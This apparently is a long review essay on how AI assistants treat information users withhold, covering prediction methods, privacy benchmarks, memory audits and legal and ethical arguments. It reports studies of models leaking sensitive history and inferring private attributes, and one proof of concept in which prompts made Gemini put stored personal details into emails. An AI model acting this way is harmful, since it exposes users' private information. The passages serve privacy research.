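Someone deciding whether to share information also needs to know what difference it would make. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes systems that let people choose which personal attributes to report and show them the expected gain in accuracy. In these systems, reporting an attribute must reduce the expected error for the people who report it, and people who report nothing must do at least as well as they would under a generic model that does not use those attributes.

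The paper's example has 101 people in four groups, defined by age and sex. A generic model makes 50 mistakes. A personalised model makes 24, but all of them concern older women, for whom the generic model was always right. If people can choose whether to report their age and sex, older women decline, and the number of mistakes falls to zero. Young men get the same prediction either way, so the system has no reason to ask them for this information.

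To build such a system, a developer trains a pool of models and assigns the best one to each combination of reported attributes. The developer then removes any question whose answer does not reliably improve predictions for the people who would give it. A sequential version asks about one attribute at a time. One system, which predicts deaths in intensive care, tells HIV-positive patients aged 30 or over that reporting their age should reduce errors by 21.5%. It does not ask younger HIV-positive patients for their age because the answer would not improve their predictions.

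Joren and colleagues tested these systems on six clinical datasets. In five of them, conventional personalised models made predictions significantly worse for at least one group. The sequential systems had lower overall error rates on all six datasets and requested between 58% and 92% of the attributes on average. However, one group in one dataset still had significantly worse predictions than under the generic model, so the systems did not fully meet the conditions set for them.

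Most of the improvement in accuracy came from using several models. In the sleep apnoea data, letting people opt out reduced the error rate only from 29.1% to 28.9%. Assigning different models to different groups reduced it to 24.1%.

The study also shows the danger of guessing what people decline to report. In the intensive care data, one personalised model had an error rate of 20.7% when patients reported their attributes. When the researchers filled in the attributes from similar patients, it rose to 29.4%, compared with about 22% for the generic model.

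The researchers assumed that people would share information whenever it improved the predictions made about them, and did not test how real people respond to the displayed gains. They also note that some people prefer an inaccurate prediction. For example, a patient waiting for a transplant might want the model to overestimate their risk of organ failure.

### When the missing signal is the preference itself

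PUC requires outcome data for users who withhold information as well as those who share it. An insurer has this data because it eventually pays every customer's medical bills. An assistant sometimes has it too. If a user hides their location but books restaurants through the assistant, the bookings show which suggestions worked, and a developer could use PUCIDA unchanged.

In the evening-reminder example, the missing record is the only evidence of what the user wants. PUC requires the prediction for each withholder to be the proportion of all 1,000 users who want quiet. This is 0.42 + 0.30p, where p is the unknown proportion of withholders who want quiet. Its worst-case bounds are 42% and 72%, so the data do not identify the PUC prediction.

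PUCIDA would still produce a prediction. A developer would have to leave the 300 withholders out of the training data because they have no outcomes to learn from. The only entries without a record would then be copies of sharers, so the model would predict 60% for every withholder. In the insurance example, the same procedure would predict $4,000, the average of the two sharers, instead of $24,000.

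Predicting the sharers' average does not use the refusal, but with no other features, it is the correct PUC prediction only if withholders have the same preferences as sharers on average. With other features, this must hold among users with the same features, a condition that the missing-at-random assumption (MAR) implies. In world B, where 90% of withholders want quiet, the correct PUC prediction is 69%.

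Leemann and colleagues show that assigning withholders the sharers' average can produce less accurate predictions than never collecting the optional signal. In their counterexample, every sharer has an outcome of 1 and every withholder has an outcome of 0. If 70% of people share, a model without the optional signal predicts 0.7 for everyone and has an average squared error of 0.21. A rule that gives withholders the sharers' average predicts 1 for everyone and has an error of 0.30.

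In a related result, Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026) prove in *Prediction with Missing Data* that standard methods can learn predictions that ignore which inputs are missing, under conditions weaker than MAR. Self-censoring violates one of these conditions, which is that, given the observed inputs, an outcome's value does not affect whether it is missing.

A valid shadow variable can supply the missing baseline. In the earlier example, answers to the setup question about muting notifications implied that 90% of withholders want quiet. A developer can combine that result with the sharers' records to calculate the PUC prediction for each setup answer.

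| Estimated chance that a withholder wants quiet | Said yes at setup | Said no at setup |
|---|---|---|
| Using the refusal | 96% | 72% |
| PUC, using all users with the same setup answer | 86% | 39% |
| Using only sharers with the same setup answer | 80% | 30% |

The choice between the last two rows can change what the assistant does. If disturbing someone who wants quiet is twice as bad as missing a welcome reminder, as originally assumed, silence is better when the chance of wanting quiet is above one third. For a withholder who said no at setup, the assistant stays silent if it uses PUC but sends a reminder if it uses the sharers' average. If the shadow-variable assumption is correct, 72% of these people want quiet, so the reminder would usually be a mistake.

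A developer without a shadow variable can sometimes act on the range alone. In the original example, silence is better above one third, so a rule that ignores refusals leads to silence at every value from 42% to 72%. For medication reminders, silence is better only above two thirds, so the range does not settle the choice. It is still much narrower than the range of 0% to 100% for withholders alone. Ignoring the refusal reduces uncertainty about the number the developer needs, but not about what withholders want.

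Truthful classifiers also fit preferences imperfectly, because they assume that everyone wants the same result, such as a loan, whereas some users want reminders and others want silence. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) studies what happens when preferences differ. It proves that finding the best truthful rule without randomness is then NP-hard, even with only three possible outcomes, such as no reminder, a silent notification and an alarm. This means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. A developer can still find the best randomised rule efficiently, or try every rule if there are only a few types of user. But truthful rules solve less of the problem when an assistant shares its users' goals, because users may still withhold information for other reasons, such as fear of a leak.

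Participatory systems fit better because they assume that people want accurate predictions. However, the gain they show to users who withhold information may be estimated from users who share it, whose preferences may differ. Suppose the assistant sends no evening reminders to users who don't share the record. That policy would deny 40% of sharers reminders they want, so the assistant might tell a withholder that sharing should reduce their average loss by 0.40 per reminder. In world B, only 10% of withholders want reminders, so the true average gain is 0.10.

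Joren and colleagues warn that data collected once people can opt out may have this bias. Their data had clear categories, such as age and sex, with enough people in each to measure the gain. For unstructured data, which would include an assistant's chat histories, they suggest the gain may be measurable with several observations per person. They think continuous attributes may be harder.

### What ignoring a refusal can cost the user

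An insurance customer who withholds information usually benefits when the company ignores the refusal, because it would otherwise charge a higher premium. With preferences, no single outcome is better for every user in the way a lower premium is. A user who wants quiet is better off if the assistant correctly guesses this from the refusal, at least for tonight's reminder.

The medication reminders show how ignoring a refusal can hurt the user. Suppose 75% of withholders want quiet. The PUC prediction is then 0.42 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 64.5%, just below the two-thirds threshold, so the assistant sends the reminder. The average loss for withholders is 0.75, compared with 0.50 if the assistant had used the refusal and stayed silent. The developer knows the correct baseline here, so the higher loss comes from ignoring the refusal, not from a bad estimate.

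Catoire and colleagues describe a medical case in which ignoring missing information could be dangerous. A patient with a severe brain injury may be unable to tell doctors what medication they take, so the absence of that information is evidence of such an injury. The patient has not refused anything and would presumably want the doctors to use that evidence. An assistant that ignores all missing information does not need to know whether the user withheld it deliberately, but it loses useful evidence when nobody chose to withhold it.

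The same trade-off affects models designed to rely less on information that is often missing. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) notes that such models may predict less accurately than those with missingness indicators when missingness is related to the outcome.

Ignoring refusals has one advantage for accuracy. If the reasons for missing data changed between training and use, a correctly estimated prediction that ignores the gaps would remain valid, provided that users' preferences stayed the same. Catoire and colleagues point out that such a change can cancel the benefit of using the gaps. That benefit may be small even without a change, since using refusals barely raised profits in Lin's smartwatch simulation.

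## What language-model assistants do with missing and withheld information

A developer can train a prediction model to ignore missing information, as the previous section explains. But most assistants run on general language models that process a user's history as text, and only experiments can show how those models handle missing information. Researchers have tested whether models can detect when missing information is meaningful, whether they avoid sensitive information, and how their replies affect what users disclose later.

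### Judging when absence is evidence

Suppose an assistant's memory doesn't mention a nut allergy. If the memory contains a complete list of the user's allergies, the user has no nut allergy, but if it contains only a few notes from past chats, the assistant cannot tell. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models make this distinction.

The CROWN-QA benchmark includes 2,500 pairs of invented examples. The examples in a pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in how much the record covers. One question is whether any paper at a conference had a title containing "calibrated retrieval", and the model sees a list of titles, none of which contains that phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the correct answer is "no". If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, or a complete index of only the main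 track, the correct answer is "unknown".

A model can make two kinds of error:

- Over-closure is answering "no" when the record does not fully cover the question.
- Under-closure is answering "unknown" when the record does fully cover it.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is the over-closure rate and the second is the under-closure rate.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
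|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| States the rule | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| States the rule and asks for step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| States the rule and makes "unknown" the default | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| States the rule and asks the model to check its answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |

Without guidance, all three models were more prone to over-closure. They answered both questions in a pair correctly 43%, 48% and 23% of the time. Stating the rule and asking for reasoning raised these figures to 68%, 80% and 71%. Other prompts mostly reduced one error but increased the other. For example, making "unknown" the default halved Qwen's over-closure rate but more than doubled its under-closure rate.

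The models had most trouble when only the type of source implied that a list was incomplete. Even with the rule and step-by-step reasoning, they correctly answered "unknown" for only 7% to 22% of these partial records. They answered correctly for at least 92% of the matching complete records.

The same weakness appeared with real lists of research papers. When given the rule and asked to reason, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right for every complete list and for 98% of lists that were complete only for a narrower question, but for just 28% of partial lists.

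An assistant's memory of a user is usually incomplete, and may not be labelled as such. Over-closure is therefore the more worrying error, because the assistant could assume that a user who never mentioned an allergy doesn't have one.

CROWN-QA covers records and lists, not people, and nobody in it withholds information. It accepts only "no" or "unknown" as an answer, so it cannot measure whether a model adjusts a probability by the right amount after someone refuses to answer. All three models are small, so larger ones may do better.

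### Leaving sensitive history alone

Users may also tell an assistant something for one purpose and not want it to come up elsewhere. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 2,400 ordinary requests with an invented chat history that includes a sensitive disclosure. In one case, the user asks for a quiet Saturday plan that will help them "feel like myself again". The history mentions painting and cycling, but also a gender transition and an LGBTQ support group. Suggesting sketching and a bike ride uses the history well, but suggesting that the user reconnect with the LGBTQ community brings up something they had not raised in the request.

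GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how much it used earlier information that the request neither contained nor asked for. The models received no history, the full history, or extracts chosen by one of three memory systems. In a further test, the researchers added one sentence urging restraint to the prompt for Mem0, one of those systems.

| Model | No history | Full history | Memory systems | Mem0 with restraint |
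|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 11.2 | 8.9 to 26.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 70.9 | 51.3 to 72.0 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.1 | 83.0 | 57.4 to 79.5 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 | 82.2 | 69.7 to 81.4 | 0.1 |

Giving the model less of the history did not solve the problem. The memory systems passed on the main sensitive disclosure in only 23% to 30% of cases, but scores were about as high when they left it out. Other sensitive entries or summaries could still reach the model.

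The one-sentence instruction to show restraint worked much better, which suggests that the models can leave sensitive history alone but often do not by default. However, the researchers tested it only on requests that gave no reason to use the history, so the results do not show whether it would also stop an assistant from using sensitive information when the user wants that information used.

When the user invited the assistant to draw on earlier conversations, models' use of the sensitive disclosure rose by 27 to 41 points on a 100-point scale, but they also tended to bring in more than the user had asked for. In a smaller test of 40 cases per model, where the user reopened the sensitive topic, three of the four models went beyond the request in at least 80% of cases.

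These scores reflect one cautious policy, under which an assistant should use sensitive history only when the current request gives it a reason to, but some users might welcome the reminder about the support group. The scores also count only visible use of the history, so a model could still score zero if the history shaped its advice without being mentioned. Because the users had disclosed the information themselves, the test measures restraint in using known facts, not the ability to guess withheld ones.

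### What commercial assistants store and reveal

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited the free versions of five commercial assistants in June and July 2026. They invented two people, each with 83 personal attributes. Posing as these people, they mentioned the attributes while asking the assistants for help with everyday tasks. In some conversations, the person never asked the assistant to remember anything. In others, the person pasted in text, such as an email, that happened to contain words like "remember".

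The researchers then deleted the chat history but kept the stored memory. They counted an attribute as stored if it appeared in the memory page that users can see or if the assistant revealed it when asked directly. Finally, they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes stored, no request to remember | 80.7% | 33.7% | 39.8% | 31.3% |
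| Attributes stored, pasted text with "remember" | 84.3% | 44.6% | 65.1% | 47.0% |
| Attributes visible to the user, no request to remember | 39.8% | 0% | 0% | 25.3% |
| Direct questions that revealed the attribute after deletion, no request to remember | 26.7% | 0.0% | 23.8% | 0.6% |

Users who check the memory page to decide what to delete may therefore miss much of what an assistant has stored. The fifth assistant, the companion chatbot Replika, showed 38.6% of the attributes on its memory page. After an attribute was deleted, Replika still revealed it in response to 13.4% of direct questions.

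The figures after deletion may partly reflect delay, because the researchers waited only two days and OpenAI may take up to 30 days to complete some deletions. The audit shows that deletion can be incomplete, but it covered only two invented people. It did not test the switches that turn memory off, so it does not show what an assistant does when a user disables memory from the start.

Stored information can also reach other people. As a proof of concept, Jarin and colleagues used prompts designed to make Gemini include stored information in emails it sent for the user. Of the 83 attributes, 59 appeared in at least one email, including a home address and details of a miscarriage.

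An assistant can also reveal an attribute without naming it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer routine messages about hotels, travel, meals and meetings for invented users. Each user's memory contained evidence of one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. In the cases they scored, the model could complete the task without that evidence. If a reply to a hotel requested a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, the recipient could guess that the guest had diabetes.

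To measure this, the researchers gave each reply to another language model and asked it to guess the sender's private attributes. They subtracted the rate of correct guesses for replies written without the sensitive evidence, to correct for lucky guesses. The table compares direct disclosure, where the reply names the attribute, with inferential leakage, where the guessing model's first guess is correct. The privacy prompt was an instruction to share only the personal details the recipient needed.

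| Model | Direct, ordinary prompt | Inferential, ordinary prompt | Direct, privacy prompt | Inferential, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

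The privacy prompt almost eliminated direct disclosure for most models but left much of the inferential leakage. More reasoning did not solve this. With the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol's inferential leakage was 24.8% at low reasoning effort and 23.9% at high effort.

Deleting the attribute's name from memory also made little difference. When the researchers deleted words such as "type 1 diabetes" but kept details such as insulin purchases, GPT-6.1 Sol's inferential leakage under the privacy prompt fell from 21.0% to 20.6%. A user who deletes a diagnosis from an assistant's memory may therefore need to delete related records too.

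These rates are a worst case in one respect, because Huang and colleagues generated five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute. The guesser was also a language model instructed to look for private attributes, and a busy hotel clerk might notice less. The test measures what an assistant reveals to a third party about facts already in its memory, but not whether it would work out a fact the user had withheld.

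### How remembered details draw out more

An assistant's use of memory can also change what users say next. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, describe a loop:

1. The assistant's memory records a fact or a hint, such as a user's comment about changing shifts.
2. In a later conversation, the assistant mentions it, often by taking it for granted. It might offer advice that makes sense only for a shift worker.
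3. The user confirms it, corrects it, declines to discuss it or lets it pass.
4. The assistant stores a summary of the conversation, which may include new details from the user or a guess that the user never corrected.

To measure the effect, the researchers used a language model to simulate 300 users, each with 24 attributes from a real respondent to a US Census Bureau survey. Every user had 80 conversations with an assistant that could consult its memory and 80 with one that could not. Both assistants stored summaries in the same way, so any difference in the summaries came from the conversations. A model then tried to infer the attributes from all the summaries.

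| Assistant's model | Attributes inferred, with memory | Attributes inferred, without memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 55% |

The gap took time to develop. Early on, the assistant with memory could end up with less revealing summaries than the other assistant because its conversations were shorter. Its summaries later became the more revealing ones, even though its users still wrote less.

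The timing within conversations suggests that the assistant's replies caused the difference. In their opening messages, users revealed the value of an attribute about equally often with memory (21.2%) and without it (20.5%). In later messages, after the assistant had replied, the rates were 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without it.

The researchers tested this by removing all mentions of some attributes from the assistant's replies for ten conversations. Users then stated the value of 37 of every 1,000 such attributes for the first time, compared with 58 of every 1,000 attributes left alone. The reduction was 2.3 times as large as expected if each mention affected only the user's next message. One mention therefore seems to lead to further mentions and disclosures.

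The effect largely disappeared when the assistant was instructed not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm a personal attribute unless the user raised it. In tests with two of the models, the proportion of attributes inferred fell from 58% to 53%, the same as without memory. Helpfulness ratings stayed about the same, and ratings of consistency with earlier conversations fell only from 4.5 to 4.2 out of 5. Removing personal clues from users' messages lowered the proportion further, to 49%, but reduced the consistency rating to 3.3.

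Simulated users may confirm an assistant's assumptions more or less readily than people do. In a pilot study, eight people each had 30 conversations about matters in their own lives and were told not to state any of eight attributes. The model correctly inferred three to six of the eight for every participant. Seven participants had at least one correctly inferred attribute that they did not remember stating. For all eight people, the model first inferred more attributes in conversations where it could consult its memory than in those where it could not. The pilot is too small to show how large the effect is, but it suggests that deciding not to state something does little to prevent a model from inferring it.

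### What happens when a user declines

Kaneko and colleagues also used their simulations to test how a refusal affects a model's guesses. In one version, they instructed the simulated users not to state or confirm any attribute, and the users sometimes declined to discuss one that the assistant had mentioned. The researchers chose a sensitive value for each of five attributes in advance, then compared the model's next guesses after a refusal with its guesses when the assistant had mentioned the attribute but the user had not refused.

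| Sensitive value | Refusal rate, users with it | Refusal rate, other users | Correct guesses for users with it, without and with a refusal | Correct guesses for other users, without and with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No health insurance | 21% | 7% | 27%, 41% | 90%, 71% |
| Not a citizen | 24% | 5% | 23%, 39% | 94%, 80% |
| Has a disability | 18% | 6% | 29%, 38% | 86%, 74% |
| Unemployed | 15% | 6% | 24%, 31% | 91%, 83% |
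| Very low income | 12% | 5% | 33%, 37% | 75%, 68% |

Users without health insurance were three times as likely to refuse to answer as users with it, so a refusal was evidence of being uninsured. After a refusal, the model guessed "uninsured" more often, which made its guesses more accurate for uninsured users and less accurate for insured ones. Refusing therefore tended to expose the users who had something sensitive to hide.

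Declining also did not help remove mistakes. When the assistant repeated an incorrect value from memory, the new summary included that value in 71% of cases if the user refused to discuss it and in 70% if the user let it pass.

This evidence has a serious weakness, because the simulated users chose when to refuse. A user who declined to discuss insurance might have left other clues in the same conversation that changed the guess. The refusals also reflect what one language model, Claude Sonnet 5, treats as sensitive. A stronger test would use pairs of conversations, as CROWN-QA uses pairs of records. The two conversations would be identical except that the user declines to answer a question in one and the assistant never asks it in the other.

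A search found no other direct tests of how models treat a user who declines to answer a question, and no tests of how they treat a user who has switched off a signal such as location or memory. It is therefore unclear whether an assistant that can see a disabled setting would draw conclusions from it.

### Why attempts to hide information often fail

People who want to keep something from an assistant have to recognise which of their words give it away. Wang, Taft and colleagues tested this with 240 US adults in *Beyond PII* (2025). Each participant read four short texts and judged which of eight attributes, such as age, occupation or place of birth, a language model could infer from each. They identified the correct attribute 48% of the time on average, against 40% for random guessing. Location was easiest to spot and occupation hardest.

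The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer it. Participants succeeded in 28% of cases, compared with 50% for ChatGPT given the same information. Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal details, succeeded in 24% or 12% of the texts where it detected such details, depending on its setting.

Many participants changed the wrong words. One text said that an MBA had opened doors "career-wise & personally". One participant hid the writer's level of education by replacing "MBA" with "my degree". Another removed "career-wise" but kept "MBA", which still revealed the level of education.

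To compare strategies, the researchers examined 124 of the rewrites.

| Strategy | Share of rewrites using it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Leaving something out | 33% | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 19% | 67% |
| Making the text ambiguous | 11% | 71% |
| Adding misleading information | 10% | 58% |

These success rates are too high to apply to rewrites in general, because the researchers chose similar numbers of successful and unsuccessful rewrites where they could. Comparing the strategies still suggests that people most often chose the least effective one. The participants were also rewriting invented online comments, not their own messages. They might try harder to protect their own information, but outside a survey nobody would tell them which attribute was at risk.

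Deciding which facts to hide is difficult even when the facts are few and clearly labelled. In another experiment, participants answered six questions about themselves, such as whether they were married, whether they had children and which ice cream flavour they preferred. They then chose which of the six answers to hide to stop an algorithm from guessing one of them. Hiding an answer cost 20 pence. Participants also lost £2 times the probability the algorithm assigned to the true answer, so hiding another answer was worthwhile only if it lowered that probability by more than ten percentage points.

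Fewer than 40% of their decisions were optimal. The best choice depended on how a person compared with others. Married people with children did best to hide both facts, since having children suggests being married. Unmarried people with children did best to reveal that they had children, because the algorithm then wrongly predicted that they were married.

Participants who were told that the algorithm used correlations between answers made fewer optimal choices than those who were not. The explanation helped some people notice that views on nuclear power were related to gender, but it also led people to see correlations that did not exist and to hide too much.

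This algorithm inferred nothing from people's decisions to hide answers. An assistant that did would be harder to outwit, because users would have to consider what it could infer from their refusals as well as their disclosures.

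## When withholding should be treated as a boundary

An assistant that could work out what a user withheld still has to decide whether it should. That depends on whether the refusal sets a boundary, meaning a limit on what the assistant may collect, infer, store or use. One view is that a refusal is evidence like any other, and another is that an assistant should draw no conclusion from it. An intermediate view is that an assistant may infer that the user wants something kept private, but should not try to infer what it is.

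### Using a refusal like any other evidence

Drawing inferences from a refusal can help the user. In the earlier medication example, an assistant that ignored refusals raised withholders' average loss from 0.50 to 0.75. There is also a philosophical case for drawing them. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) defends the "Inference Principle", which holds that someone who obtains information legitimately can draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

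In one of Mainz's examples, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys don't work properly, which Smith did not realise he had revealed. Mainz argues that if every step towards a conclusion is legitimate, it is hard to see how the conclusion could violate a right. He also relies on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's claim that knowing a fact about someone cannot violate their privacy, although how someone finds it out can. By this reasoning, an assistant that legitimately knows a user switched off a record may infer whatever that suggests.

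Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, argue that people cannot waive a right unintentionally, so someone who makes information public without realising what others could infer from it keeps a right to privacy over the inferred facts. They discuss Samaritans Radar, an app that a suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014. It scanned public tweets for signs of distress and alerted followers who had signed up, without telling the people who wrote the tweets. The charity argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but public anger led it to withdraw the app nine days after launch.

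Another of Rumbold and Wilson's examples, which Mainz quotes, is closer to a refusal. Annabel, an actress, is hiding a rare genetic disorder, and Sherlock Holmes works it out from stories she tells at a party. Rumbold and Wilson accept that Holmes infringes her right to privacy if he makes the effort to work this out while knowing that she wants to keep it private. An assistant has similar knowledge when a user deliberately refuses to tell it something.

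Mainz replies that this would create absurd duties. For example, a man who knows that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican would have to avoid looking at his neighbour's truck if the neighbour wanted to keep his politics private. Mainz adds that if consent is an act of communication, people can sometimes waive a right without meaning to.

The first reply is much weaker when software makes the inference. People often cannot help drawing a conclusion, but a developer can prevent a system from using refusals in its predictions, as Protected User Consent does. Mainz also acknowledges in a footnote that when people withdraw consent from a company such as Google, we normally take them to mean that the company should make no further inferences. The Inference Principle is therefore a poor defence of guessing information that a user has deliberately chosen not to share.

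The philosopher Lauritz Munch argues for a "symmetry thesis", which Mainz discusses: as far as privacy is concerned, inferring someone's private information statistically is morally no different from seeing it with an X-ray device. The comparison is most convincing when both kinds of evidence are about equally strong, so it applies better to the earlier 96% estimate that a particular withholder wants quiet than to a guess that is barely better than chance. Mainz replies that the X-ray obtains its information illegitimately, whereas an inference can start from information that someone legitimately holds.

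### Drawing nothing from it

*Analogous Wrongs* (Schneider, 2024) compares privacy violations with discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse for an illicit reason, such as their race. In Schneider's account, a privacy violation is a belief about someone that is wrongful because it relies on an illicit reason. If a user's refusal to share information counts as such a reason, an assistant should not use it even to reach a true and helpful conclusion.

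There is also a practical argument from criminal law. In *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* (2000), Daniel Seidmann and Alex Stein argue that a right to silence protects innocent suspects by giving guilty ones an alternative to lying. If courts could hold silence against suspects, more guilty suspects would lie, and judges and juries would have less reason to believe innocent suspects who told the truth.

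Suppose an assistant asks 100 users whether they take a medicine that makes alcohol dangerous. Thirty do, and ten of those would rather not say. If the assistant treats silence as a yes, those ten may answer no, which would make 10 of the 80 "no" answers false. If silence has no consequences, the ten can stay silent and all 70 "no" answers will be true. This argument for protecting silence is weaker for an assistant than for a court. Silence is safer than lying for a suspect because other evidence may expose the lie, but an assistant seldom checks what users tell it, so they have less reason to choose silence over lying.

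The main problem with inferring nothing from a refusal is that the assistant would have no reason to stop asking. It would treat the user like someone who had never seen the question, and might look for the same information elsewhere. An assistant could obey a refusal without inferring anything if the user expressed it through a control with a fixed function, such as a switch that turns off location collection. But if a user says "let's not get into that", the assistant has to work out what "that" covers.

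### Inferring the wish but not the content

An assistant that infers only that the user wants to withhold information can stop asking for it without guessing what it is. The assistant still has to judge whether the user withheld it deliberately and how far that wish extends.

In the earlier example of a record that is off by default, the record was missing for about 63% of users, but only 13% had chosen to leave it off. About 21% of the missing records were therefore deliberate refusals. Suppose that ignoring a real boundary is four times as bad as respecting one the user never set. If w is the chance that the gap is deliberate, the assistant should treat it as a boundary when:

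4w > 1 − w, or w > 1/5

The gap in this example barely passes the test. A log of who changed the setting would remove most of the guesswork, and the assistant never has to estimate whether this user wants quiet.

A serious objection is that a user's wish for privacy is sometimes hard to separate from the information she is withholding. If she answers questions about diet, sleep and exercise but declines one about pregnancy, concluding that she wants to keep the subject private already hints at the answer. A stored note such as "do not mention pregnancy" could reveal the answer to anyone who reads it.

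A user's choice of what to withhold can itself reveal information. The developer can reduce this problem by storing the limit in broader terms, such as "health", and by keeping the refusal out of any model that predicts personal attributes. Telling a language model not to guess may not be enough, since in Kaneko and colleagues' simulations the model's guesses changed after a user declined to discuss something. Some information will still leak, but inferring only that the user doesn't want to discuss the topic is easier to defend than the alternatives, because it lets the assistant honour the refusal without using it to discover what the user withheld.

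### How far a refusal reaches

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) offers a way to describe how far a refusal extends. Contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy. A patient may tell a doctor about an illness and reasonably object if an employer finds out. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) specifies a flow by five parameters, shown here for a phone that shares its location.

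| Parameter | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject | The user |
| Sender | The user's phone |
| Recipient | The assistant's developer |
| Information type | Precise location |
| Transmission principle | Only if the user consents |

A transmission principle is a condition on the flow of information, and consent is one of many such conditions. A user who turns off location withdraws consent for the flow in the table, but that doesn't settle whether the assistant may guess their city from a message, which is a different flow. Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded that the theory may also need a parameter for how the recipient uses the information.

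The 2019 paper is mainly about such inferences. Companies often assume that permission to hold basic data also covers whatever they can infer from it. The retailer Target, for example, analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. Nissenbaum argues that the norms for information about vitamins do not automatically apply to information about pregnancy, and that the possibility of inferring pregnancy from purchases might even justify tighter limits on the purchase data. Similarly, if the norm is that Facebook learns users' sexual orientation only when they post it, inferring it from their friends is a prima facie violation.

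Existing norms may simply favour powerful companies, an objection Nissenbaum anticipates, and few norms for AI assistants are settled. Contextual integrity therefore also evaluates a practice by its effects on people's interests, on ethical and political values, and on the purposes of the context.

An AI model can guess where someone lives from very little information. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 read a Reddit post about waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection and correctly guessed that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

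Whether switching off location also rules out guesses about where the user is depends partly on how the control is labelled. A switch labelled "precise location" may still allow a rough estimate. If the label is only "location", many users would reasonably expect it to cover guesses too. When the label is unclear, the broader reading is safer because users would at most have to answer a question about which city they mean. Under the narrower reading, the assistant may do what they tried to prevent.

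| Source of location | What the assistant should do while location is off |
|---|---|
| A city the user names in a request | Use it for that request |
| A clue in a message, such as "hook turn" | Ask for the city if the request needs one; do not add a guess to the profile |
| The IP address | Leave it out of personalisation |
| The disabled setting | Draw no conclusion about where the user is |

The broad reading also has limits. A user who asks for lunch near Leeds station wants the assistant to use that location, and refusing would not protect anything. The user has shared a location for one request without turning general location sharing back on.

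### Legal limits on penalising a refusal

European and Californian law protect people who refuse, but they address penalties for refusing more directly than inferences drawn from a refusal. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is not freely given if people cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and does not make earlier processing unlawful. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that users must be able to refuse data uses that a service does not need and still use the service. The court allowed the company to charge an appropriate fee for this alternative if necessary.

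These rules apply when a company relies on consent. If it relies on another legal ground, such as its legitimate interests, users may instead have a right to object. The GDPR can also cover inferences. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR's special protection for sensitive data extends to data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation.

The California Consumer Privacy Act prohibits businesses from retaliating against people who use their rights under it, for example by charging them more or giving them worse service. But it allows a difference in price or service that is reasonably related to the value of the person's data. The Act counts inferences used to build a profile of someone's preferences as personal information. After a person opts out of the sale or sharing of their data, the business must wait at least 12 months before asking them to opt back in.

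A restaurant search needs the user's location, so worse results without it are not obviously a penalty for withholding it. Slowing down every answer for someone who turned off their location would be much harder to justify.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt propose more direct limits in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). Before drawing a high-risk inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable. People could challenge the inference afterwards. An inference from someone's refusal to answer might be reliable but still fail because the refusal is not an acceptable basis for it. The proposal needs a standard for what is acceptable, which contextual integrity could help supply.

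### How 18 users judged inferences about themselves

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked regular ChatGPT users how they felt about such guesses. Their tool analysed each participant's exported chats and showed them inferences alongside the messages behind each one. Participants picked one inference in each of six categories, such as relationships and interests, and the tool added the one it ranked most sensitive among the rest. The 18 participants rated 215 inferences.

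Participants were more interested than upset, with average ratings of 4.33 and 1.67 on a five-point scale. Their average comfort with the inferences was 3.97, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

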